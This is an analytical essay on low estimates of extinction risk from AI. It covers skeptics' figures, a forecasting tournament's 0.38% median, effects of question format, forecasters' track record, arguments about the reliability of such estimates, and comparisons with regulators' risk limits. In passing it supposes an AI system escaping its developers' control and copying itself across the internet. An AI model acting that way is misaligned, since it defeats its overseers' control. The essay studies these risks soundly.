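Yann LeCun's best-known estimate is a comparison with asteroids. In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, he said the existential risk from AI was about the same as that of an asteroid wiping us out, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, while his debating partner Melanie Mitchell called it negligible. By April 2024 he was saying that AI was less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. He gave no time frame in either case. Lists of p(doom) figures usually enter him as "below 0.01%", but the chance of extinction by asteroid this century is commonly supposed to be under one in a million, so his estimate can differ by a factor of a hundred depending on how the comparison is converted into a number.

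LeCun explained his confidence to the Canadian outlet The Hub shortly before the debate. He said that making AI safe is an engineering problem like making turbojets safe, which nobody could have done in 1930, before turbojets existed. He expected developers to start with systems much less intelligent than humans, test them in isolation and improve them gradually. He thought these systems would have no desire to dominate, because that desire comes from our evolution as a social species and not from intelligence. If bad actors had powerful AI, the more numerous and better-funded good ones would have more powerful AI. And if nobody could make such systems safe, people would not build them, just as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars.

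These low estimates largely assume that people will take precautions. LeCun's is the risk that remains after engineers have worked hard on safety and abandoned whatever they could not make safe, so nobody can use it to show that the work is unnecessary. The same is true of a more recent estimate by the software engineer known as 15, the founder of 15.ai, who in September 2026 put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% on the grounds that humanity would always find ways to intervene.

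LeCun also made his confidence depend on a technical prediction. He told The Hub that language models like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if scaled up to human-level intelligence. He did not believe scaling could achieve that, and he bet that such models would disappear within five years, replaced by more controllable designs. He said he had a possible design in mind but had not built it. The bet runs until mid-2028, and the leading AI agents of 2026 still run on language models. Someone who expects these models to keep improving can't simply adopt LeCun's estimate, because he did not offer it for that case.

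He has not become more worried in public. In May 2026, he called the warnings from AI executives "extremely destructive" and said that some high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction (Fortune, 2026).

Others have given even lower estimates. In 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said 0%. The software engineer Grady Booch compared the probability with that of all the oxygen in his room moving into one corner and suffocating him. That is physically possible, but so improbable that the difference between Booch's estimate and zero could not affect any practical decision.

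### Percentages and odds

The organizers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers gave people from the same sample examples of rare events and asked them to answer in the form "one in X". Although no new evidence about extinction had come to light between the two surveys, the median fell by about six orders of magnitude, to one in 30 million by one account and one in 15 million by another.

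Seeing a percentage scale may have led people to pick a number between 1 and 99. Most people hear percentages used for elections and rain, and odds used for rare events such as lottery wins and lightning strikes. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that many people think extinction is "possible, but extremely unlikely", and choose very different numbers to express this depending on the format. To this commenter, 0.1% feels low and one in a thousand feels high, although they are the same probability. The public's other answers fit this explanation. Their median estimate for extinction by nuclear war was 1% by 2030 and also 1% by 2050, so people may have used 1% to mean "very unlikely".

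If the format affected the tournament's participants in the same way, 0.38% may be far higher than what superforecasters believe. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the effect was probably smaller for them, because experts mostly had settled opinions before they arrived and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities than educated members of the public. The employee admitted that the size of the effect had surprised the team and that researchers knew little about forecasting low probabilities.

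The commenter answered that a "smaller" effect could still be very large, since the effect on the public was a factor of a million. If switching to odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about one in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about one in 330,000. That would eliminate the gap between the groups, which months of debate hardly narrowed.

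The superforecasters' other forecasts count against an effect that large. In the same format, they gave median probabilities of 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030 and 0.0043% for extinction from natural causes by 2100. People who give such small numbers do not feel limited to whole percentages. The format could still have influenced those who answered 1% or 2%, and moving a few people from just above the median to far below it would lower the median somewhat.

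There's also no reason to assume that the odds format shows what people really think. The college graduates' estimate of extinction from all causes, one in 30 million, is more than a thousand times lower than the superforecasters' estimate for natural causes alone. It's hard to believe the graduates had good grounds for thinking extinction so unlikely. The examples may have lowered their answers, just as the percentage scale raised them.

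The experiment can't separate these influences, because the follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time. Another commenter, who suspected the examples mattered more, proposed a test to distinguish them. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The other would answer in odds after seeing common ones, such as the one-in-six chance that a die lands on five. To learn anything about the 0.38%, researchers would have to run such a test on superforecasters.

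After the tournament, the institute made better methods for estimating low probabilities one of its priorities. One suggestion was to ask people whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than some other rare event. LeCun's comparison with an asteroid is an estimate of this kind. It avoids percentages, but someone still has to supply a probability for the asteroid.

### What counts as a serious estimate

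The argument that even the lowest serious estimate is high enough to act on fails if zero counts as a serious estimate. Some superforecasters answered zero, so the argument can't rely only on good forecasting records to decide which estimates are serious. Even if the zeros are excluded as rounding, at least one answer was one in 100 billion or less. With eight billion people alive, that is less than a tenth of one expected death.

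Another possible rule is that a serious estimate must come with published reasons that others can check. Thorstad's estimate of one in five million meets this rule, and may be the lowest that clearly does. If the catastrophe he considers killed everyone, his estimate would mean 1,600 expected deaths, compared with about 30 million at the superforecasters' median. Both numbers might justify some action, but the smaller would hardly justify everything the larger would.

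Dismissing every estimate below, say, 0.1% as not serious would make the argument succeed by definition, and a skeptic would be right to ignore it.

A better reply to someone with a very low estimate is to ask how sure they are of their reasoning. A person who finds Thorstad persuasive, but sees a 1% chance that Carlsmith's 5% is the better estimate, should put the risk at about 0.05%, which is 2,500 times Thorstad's figure. To stay below one in a million, that person would have to see less than a one in 50,000 chance that Carlsmith's estimate is better. Thorstad could answer that his numbers already account for the chance that he is wrong, or that other people's high estimates partly result from the percentage format and deserve little weight. Still, few people are justified in being that confident about their side of a philosophical dispute.

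This reply might persuade some skeptics to raise their estimates, but it does not change what they currently believe. If "even skeptics" refers to the estimates skeptics actually give, the share of skeptics it covers depends on the threshold. About half of the superforecasters gave estimates of at least 0.38%. Covering nearly nine in ten requires a threshold of about one in five million, which is 19,000 times lower.

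## Whether the estimates are reliable enough to compare with a threshold

An estimate is worth comparing with a threshold only if it is roughly right. Nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction by 2100, but the forecasters whose median was 0.38% also answered short-run questions, some of which can now be checked. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which covered renewable energy, carbon capture, biological and nuclear weapons, and AI.

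### The forecasters' record

On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress. These are the probabilities they gave in 2022 to what then happened:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
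| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about one in 500 by the experts'. But all four depend on how fast language models improve, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. At the other extreme, if the least likely outcome never happened without the other three, the chances would be 2.3% and 8.6% respectively. The results therefore favor the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a factor of between 4 and 65.

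The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

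Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, which is mildly encouraging for the 0.38% estimate because it is also a median. However, a median can't remove an error that most forecasters share, and most of these forecasters made the same error about AI progress.

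The same error has persisted since. In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who is more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July.

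The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize in about 2054. Todd reports that OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, even that summer top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve such a problem within the year. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail, though some of the specialists disagree that there is a problem.

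Todd's scoring is informal, and its result favors a view he argued for in March 2025, that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Other comparisons found forecasters more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close to the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The only clear underestimate was on the benchmark Cybench, by 20 percentage points. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, overestimated the pace of progress. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the actual pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and later at about 75%.

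Experts do not always forecast more accurately than generalists. In contests that began in 2021, generalist forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Their forecasts were much too low, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts' forecasts were even lower.

### From slow forecasts to low estimates

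An estimate of extinction risk from AI depends on whether dangerously capable AI will arrive by the date the estimate covers, and on how likely that AI is to kill everyone once it exists. The forecasting record is evidence about the first question. Superforecasters who expected AI to stay weak for decades should have given a low risk for that reason alone, and they now have a reason to raise their estimates. Their answers suggest a modest increase, since their median estimate was only 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070.

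The evidence so far doesn't test their judgment about what advanced AI would do. Forecasters have a better record on AI's effects than on its abilities. Todd notes that most of them expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none. A superforecaster could fairly say that they were wrong about AI's abilities but right about its effects, and that extinction is a claim about effects. But the forecasters expected AI to be much weaker than it is now, so they may have been right about its effects for the wrong reason. The absence of a catastrophe since 2022 doesn't help either side, because even the worried experts gave one only a 0.35% chance by 2030.

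Forecasters' short-run accuracy is a weak guide to whose estimates of long-run risk to trust. Of the two groups, the experts were less wrong about AI progress and more worried about extinction, but that is a comparison of only two groups, and the pattern disappears among individuals. When the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by their short-run accuracy, the most accurate quarter was not consistently more or less worried than the others. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of each long-run risk were all close to zero. The accuracy scores covered hydrogen prices as well as AI, so they measure general forecasting skill better than insight into AI.

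General forecasting skill may not carry over to long-run questions. A literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, cited in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. Some of the tournament's organizers had anticipated this difficulty. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) described the field as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

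The forecasters' record is therefore a reason to raise the low estimates, but not to replace them with the experts' estimates. Nobody can calculate how large the increase should be.

### The case for ignoring the numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that policymakers should not use such estimates, whether high or low. They accept that a 10% risk of extinction over a few decades would make AI a top priority, and that even a 1% risk of catastrophe would have drastic policy implications. They therefore have little disagreement with the claim that the threshold for action is low, but they deny that anyone has an estimate reliable enough to compare with it.

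Narayanan and Kapoor hold forecasts to a political standard as well as a scientific one. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, unlike someone betting on a horse race. If it bans the open release of AI models because of a forecast, it must be able to explain that forecast to the companies and users the ban harms. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could provide that explanation, and reject all of them for extinction from AI.

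Induction estimates a risk from past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to estimate this way, but a country's exit from the euro still resembles other withdrawals from treaties. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

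Deduction requires a theory of how the event comes about. Astronomers have one for asteroid impacts. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how much energy would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is far less well supported than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address loss of control.

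That leaves subjective judgment, backed by the forecaster's record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is the better forecaster, but their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. It would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another standard measure.

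These totals are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so luck on ordinary questions outweighs the small difference between them. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only where the true probability was below 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. Testing one particular estimate would take far fewer. If forecasters gave 0.38% to each of 790 independent events and none happened, there would be good reason to think 0.38% was too high, because the chance of that would be only 5% if the estimate were right. Researchers could find 790 suitable questions about, say, coups or bank failures.

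Being right about rare coups wouldn't show that the same people were right about extinction. Checking their small probabilities of extinction would still require a reference class, which is lacking. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows with examples that, even within one field, good forecasts of ordinary events don't guarantee good forecasts of extremes. Its methods for testing forecasts of extremes separately require data on past extremes.

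Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives zero to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while exaggerating a rare risk barely worsens the expected score. Unsure forecasters therefore have an incentive to report a number toward the high end of their range. This can't explain much of the superforecasters' 0.38%, because nobody paid them for the accuracy of their own long-run probabilities. A high report also isn't always a mistake, since someone who gives equal weight to 1% and one in a million should report the average, about 0.5%.

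### Why unreliability doesn't settle the matter

Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament before joining the forecasting platform Metaculus, published a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She argues that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but in words such as "negligible" that readers interpret differently. Like AI catastrophe, nuclear escalation has no clean reference class, but she thinks estimating its probability is still worthwhile because it makes people specify what would change their minds. She also cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began on February 24, 2022. Metaculus forecasters gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and a 70% chance on February 11, two days after a news outlet had published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine".

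The Ukraine example is about a question that resolved within weeks, so it doesn't answer the objection that nobody can check forecasts of extinction. Another of Hickman's examples supports her case better, though by accident. She imagines a skeptic who puts extinction from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, the skeptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack times a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it is already one in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's total. Nobody would notice the inconsistency if the skeptic used words like "negligible" and "more concerned" instead of numbers.

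Anyone can test whether a low estimate is consistent with a person's other beliefs without knowing the true risk. Suppose someone puts the risk at one in a million but thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI system will escape its developers' control and copy itself across the internet. If they would raise their estimate to 1% after such an escape, then to be consistent they must already put the risk at 5% of 1%, or 0.05%, at least.

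Ezra Karger made a more general reply in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, as Rodriguez and Harris report. He says decision-makers rely on implicit forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down, though he does not think forecasting is the only way to approach these problems. There is also evidence that numbers improve forecasts of rare events. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that geopolitical forecasts are less accurate when expressed in words or on scales with too few categories. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman added that the gains from precise numbers were especially large for very rare events such as mass atrocities. Unlike extinction, however, atrocities are common enough for researchers to score the forecasts.

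A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised the simpler objection that if nobody knows the probability, nobody knows that it is low. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor recommend against restricting AI development and say that restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction. That claim is itself a forecast about an event with no reference class. They also recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why governments shouldn't equally insist on policies that would help if the risk is high.

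Their best answer is that the burden of proof is unequal. They deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because people use high estimates to justify limits on freedom, and whoever wants to limit freedom must make the case. This principle is reasonable in a liberal democracy, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is. It is also open to challenge here, since the people at risk include billions who never agreed to it. Without a principle like this, unreliable estimates can't justify inaction.

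Another reader pointed out a problem that would remain even if forecasts were accurate. To judge a precaution, a government needs to know the risk without it. For an asteroid, this is easy to define as the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect it. For climate change, it is the warming expected if nobody deliberately cuts emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies have to make AI systems do what customers want in order to sell them, and part of that work also makes the systems safer. Like LeCun's estimate, the 0.38% estimate already allows for expected precautions, so it may be too low if it leads governments and companies to take fewer of them.

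### Separating ignorance from risk

A single percentage doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes recording that separately using evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of a star on only one of the six sides, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you had to name one probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

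For AI, Lohn replaces the single probability with three numbers that add up to one. *C* is the forecaster's certainty that a catastrophe will happen, *N* is the certainty that it won't, and *I* is ignorance. Then

Belief = *C*,  Plausibility = *C* + *I*,  probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*).

For the die, *C* is 1/6, *N* is 2/6 and *I* is 3/6, which gives the three answers above. Recovering the three numbers from a probability requires one more piece of information, because the same probability can go with any amount of ignorance short of total. If a forecaster gives a probability *p* and admits to ignorance *I*, Belief is *p* × (1 − *I*), and Plausibility is Belief plus *I*.

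Applied to the superforecasters' 0.38%, the formulas give:

| Ignorance | *C* | *N* | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0038 | 0.9962 | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| 50% | 0.0019 | 0.4981 | 0.19% | 50.19% |
| 90% | 0.00038 | 0.09962 | 0.038% | 90.038% |

Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold for some action is 0.1%. With no ignorance, the estimate is nearly four times the threshold. With 50% ignorance, Belief is still above the threshold, so the evidence for extinction is enough by itself to justify the action. Belief falls below the threshold once ignorance passes about 74%, and the positive evidence is then no longer enough. But the danger is also even harder to rule out, because Plausibility rises with ignorance. At 90% ignorance, Plausibility is far above the threshold.

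David Thorstad's estimate of one in five million is far below the threshold, but its Plausibility rises above 0.1% if he admits to lacking even 0.1% of the relevant information. To dismiss the danger by this standard, he would need to have 99.9% of that information, which hardly anyone could claim about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

However, Plausibility is too easy a test to use alone. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments don't worry much about alien invasion, but a person who admits to knowing little about aliens must give an invasion a high Plausibility too. A government would have to prepare for almost any unprecedented event if it acted whenever Plausibility passed a small threshold, and for almost none if it waited for Belief to pass it. Which measure to use depends on who has to make the case. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want restrictions, which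 in effect requires a high Belief. Someone who thinks developers must first show that their systems are safe is asking for a low Plausibility.

Lohn also shows that two people can disagree about the probability while agreeing about the evidence for a catastrophe. His example uses probabilities of 0.1% for the skeptics and 25% for the concerned in the adversarial collaboration, which are close to their final medians. If both groups have *C* = 0.0005, but the skeptics have 50% ignorance and the concerned have 99.8%, the formula gives exactly those probabilities. The groups would then differ only in how strong they thought the case against catastrophe was. Lohn doesn't claim that they actually believed this, and he thinks their arguments suggest different levels of Belief as well.

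Combining several people's views is harder. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, meaning neither has any evidence against a catastrophe, their combined Belief is 32%. If they are instead 85% and 80% certain of safety, their agreement is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 on safety. The other 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03 / 0.71, or about 4.2%.

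If the threshold for action is 10%, each expert's estimate alone is high enough to justify action. Combining the two estimates with Dempster's rule gives a result below the threshold, while Yager's rule doesn't settle whether the threshold is met. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful for people who have read the same arguments about AI. When the evidence isn't independent, Lohn recommends a different method that behaves roughly like an average, but concedes that no method is always best and that some give paradoxical results.

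He also concedes that Belief and Plausibility try to "quantify the unknowable", and that people have had less practice at estimating them than at estimating probabilities. He proposes that policymakers keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. The tournament asked its superforecasters only for a probability, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 99.62% their median left for survival came from evidence that humanity would be safe and how much from having no evidence either way.

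## How the low estimates compare with regulators' risk limits

Regulators also have to act on uncertain probabilities, and some have published the highest risk they will accept from a reactor, a chemical plant or an aircraft. A low estimate of AI risk can exceed some of these limits but not others. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is about half the highest risk that British regulators let an industry impose on a member of the public, but more than 30 times the cancer risk that American regulators normally accept from air pollution.

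### What each limit covers

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It considers a yearly risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have no choice about the risk. If a risk exceeds these limits, the operator must change or stop the activity, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to let it continue. HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable and usually requires no further precautions. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which in practice means adding precautions until the next one would cost far more than it is worth.

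A one-in-a-million annual risk of death is small next to a person's total risk, which HSE puts at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. In the late 1990s, fires, explosions and carbon monoxide from domestic gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year. Although this was already below the one-in-a-million line, HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because the public cared about those deaths.

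The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses the same two lines for members of the public in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft. Under its separate limit for large accidents, the total risk at any one site of accidents that kill 100 or more people should not exceed 1 in 100,000 a year. HSE's equivalent for other major industrial sites is looser, at 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 or more. HSE took that figure from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

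The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) measures the risk from reactors against the other risks people face. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the NRC's history of the policy, describes the two numerical goals it adopted in 1986. A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for an average person living within a mile of the plant. The plant should also add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles. Very roughly, 1 in 2,000 Americans dies in an accident each year, so the first goal allows an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a year.

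In *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), a rule on the industrial chemical benzene, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) presumed that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 was acceptable for the most exposed person, meaning someone who breathes the highest concentration near a plant, day and night, for 70 years. The EPA also tries to keep as many people as possible below a lifetime risk of 1 in a million. Spread over 70 years, these risks come to about 1 in 700,000 and 1 in 70 million a year. They include cancers that patients survive.

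According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each separate failure that could cause a fatal accident. The Federation assumes that a typical large aircraft has about 100 of these possible failures, so the target for all of them together is one accident per 10 million flight hours. At that rate, a passenger who spends 50 hours a year in the air faces a risk of about 1 in 200,000 a year from system failures, not counting pilot error or bad weather. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the limit as less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, or one in 114,155 years of continuous flying, which is easy to misread as the limit for all failures together.

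Dam engineers often measure risk in expected deaths, the number of people a failure would kill multiplied by its annual probability. The Canadian Dam Association's limit is 0.001 a year, according to Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations*. A dam that would kill 1,000 people if it failed could therefore have at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many large federal dams, also sets its guidelines by plotting the probability of failure against the number of deaths.

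### The estimates as annual risks

Most of these limits are annual, but the estimates of AI risk cover most of a century, so the table spreads each estimate evenly over its period. That period is 78 years for estimates that run to 2100 and about 50 years for David Thorstad's. Expected deaths are the annual risk multiplied by eight billion people.

| Estimate | Average annual risk | Expected deaths a year |
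|---|---|---|
| AI experts in 2022: 3% for extinction by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 3.1 million |
| Superforecasters in 2022: 0.38% for extinction by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | 390,000 |
| Skeptics in 2023: 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100 | 1 in 65,000 | up to 120,000 |
| Thorstad: 0.00002% for existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 1 in 250 million | up to about 30 |

Extinction would kill practically everyone, so each person's annual risk of dying in it is the same as the annual risk of extinction. The first two rows can therefore be compared directly with limits on individual risk. The other two rows concern existential catastrophe, which some people might survive, so they give an upper bound on individual risk.

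The experts' 3% is nearly four times the British limit for the public but would be within the limit for workers. The superforecasters' and skeptics' estimates fall between the two British lines, and Thorstad's is far below the lower one.

A British regulator who accepted the superforecasters' number would therefore let AI development continue but require developers to take every reasonably practicable precaution. This supports the weak conclusion, that low estimates justify some action, but it doesn't support a ban. The skeptics' lower estimate leads to the same result, because it is still about 15 times the level at which HSE usually stops asking for improvements.

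The upper British limit is lenient, however. HSE says it "rarely" matters because it reflects the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries keep their risks well below it. In 1999–2000, the annual risk of a fatal accident at work was about 1 in 21,000 in construction, 1 in 15,000 in mining and 1 in 390,000 in the service sector. The superforecasters' estimate implies that AI exposes everyone on Earth to about the same average risk of death as British construction workers faced on the job.

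The American limits are stricter, and 0.38% exceeds all of them. It is about 10 times the airline passenger's risk from system failures, 34 times the EPA's limit for the most exposed person and 100 times the NRC's goal for sudden deaths. The skeptics' 0.12% is about 3, 11 and 30 times these same limits. Thorstad's estimate is below every limit on individual risk described here, including the EPA's 1 in 70 million.

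Someone could therefore cite the EPA to show that even skeptics consider AI unacceptably dangerous, or HSE to show the opposite. The agencies' limits differ partly because they regulate different things. The nuclear guidance that introduced the British limits, still available from ONR, says that regulators do not apply precisely the same limits to every industry because people accept some hazards more readily than others.

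### The effect of timing

The superforecasters' medians put most of the risk after 2050, so spreading it evenly over 78 years doesn't match their forecasts. Their median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million, or about 1 in 8 million a year, which is well below the lower British line. Subtracting their earlier medians from their later ones gives about 1 in 67,000 a year between 2030 and 2050, and 1 in 14,000 a year from 2050 to 2100. A regulator who took these figures at face value in 2022 would have seen little reason to demand anything before 2030.

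The experts' numbers instead imply an annual risk of about 1 in 40,000 up to 2030, 1 in 1,800 between 2030 and 2050, and 1 in 2,600 after that. The risk in both later periods is well above the British limit for the public. The figures for both groups are rough because they are differences between medians, which may not match anyone's actual forecast.

Even the second half of the century may be too long a period to average over. To stay within a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the superforecasters' 0.38% risk has to be spread over at least 38 years, the skeptics' 0.12% over at least 12, and the experts' 3% over at least 300. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' total but expects most of the danger to come in the decade after AI overtakes human abilities should put the risk in that decade at about 1 in 2,600 a year, nearly four times the limit.

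Nuclear operators face this problem when they repair a damaged reactor or dismantle an old one. ONR accepts that such work can require a period of higher risk, even one that would exceed the annual limits if it lasted all year. But it tells inspectors that operators should not justify the work solely by averaging the risk over a longer period or by saying the danger will be brief. Operators must also show they have considered how to reverse the situation or regain control if something goes wrong. By that standard, a low average risk over the century would not by itself justify a few very dangerous years.

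Two other adjustments bring the superforecasters' estimate closer to the upper British line or over it. The first is to count people who die in a catastrophe that humanity survives. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, which includes the 0.38% for extinction. If everyone has at least a one-in-ten chance of dying in the other cases, each person's risk of dying by 2100 is at least

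0.38% + 0.1 × (2.13% − 0.38%) = 0.555%,

or about 1 in 14,000 a year. The second adjustment is to assume AGI by 2070, which raised the superforecasters' median for extinction to 1%. That is about 1 in 7,800 a year, which is unacceptable by the British standard. The original 0.38% stays under the line by only a factor of two, which is a small margin for an estimate this uncertain.

### Limits on total deaths

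Limits on individual risk don't depend on how many people face the risk. A 1 in 20,000 annual risk of death for each of 2,000 people living near a chemical plant means one expected death every ten years. The same risk for eight billion people means 400,000 expected deaths a year.

The superforecasters' estimate implies about 390,000 expected deaths a year, far above the regulators' limits on total deaths. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people is equivalent to 0.01 expected deaths a year. ONR's limit for an accident that kills 100 is equivalent to 0.001, the same as the Canadian limit for dams. The superforecasters' estimate is about 39 million times HSE's limit and 390 million times ONR's. Even Thorstad's estimate of one in five million, which implies about 30 expected deaths a year, is about 3,000 times HSE's limit and 30,000 times ONR's.

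The comparison with regulators' limits supports acting on skeptics' estimates, but it proves too much, because almost any nonzero estimate of extinction would be too high by this standard. The lowest nonzero estimate from a superforecaster was one in 100 billion or less. At one in 100 billion, AI would cause about 0.001 expected deaths a year, which is the limit for a dam.

But regulators wrote these limits for one site and the people around it. A limit of 0.001 expected deaths a year, spread across eight billion people, allows each person an annual risk of 1 in 8 trillion. No technology in worldwide use could meet that limit. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year, about three times the superforecasters' expected deaths from AI, and no government proposes to ban cars for that reason.

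Regulators still consider how many people are at risk. The EPA says a risk that is low for each individual may be unacceptable if enough people are exposed to it. The agency considered a fixed limit of one cancer case a year from each type of source, but decided instead to weigh the number of cases alongside other evidence.

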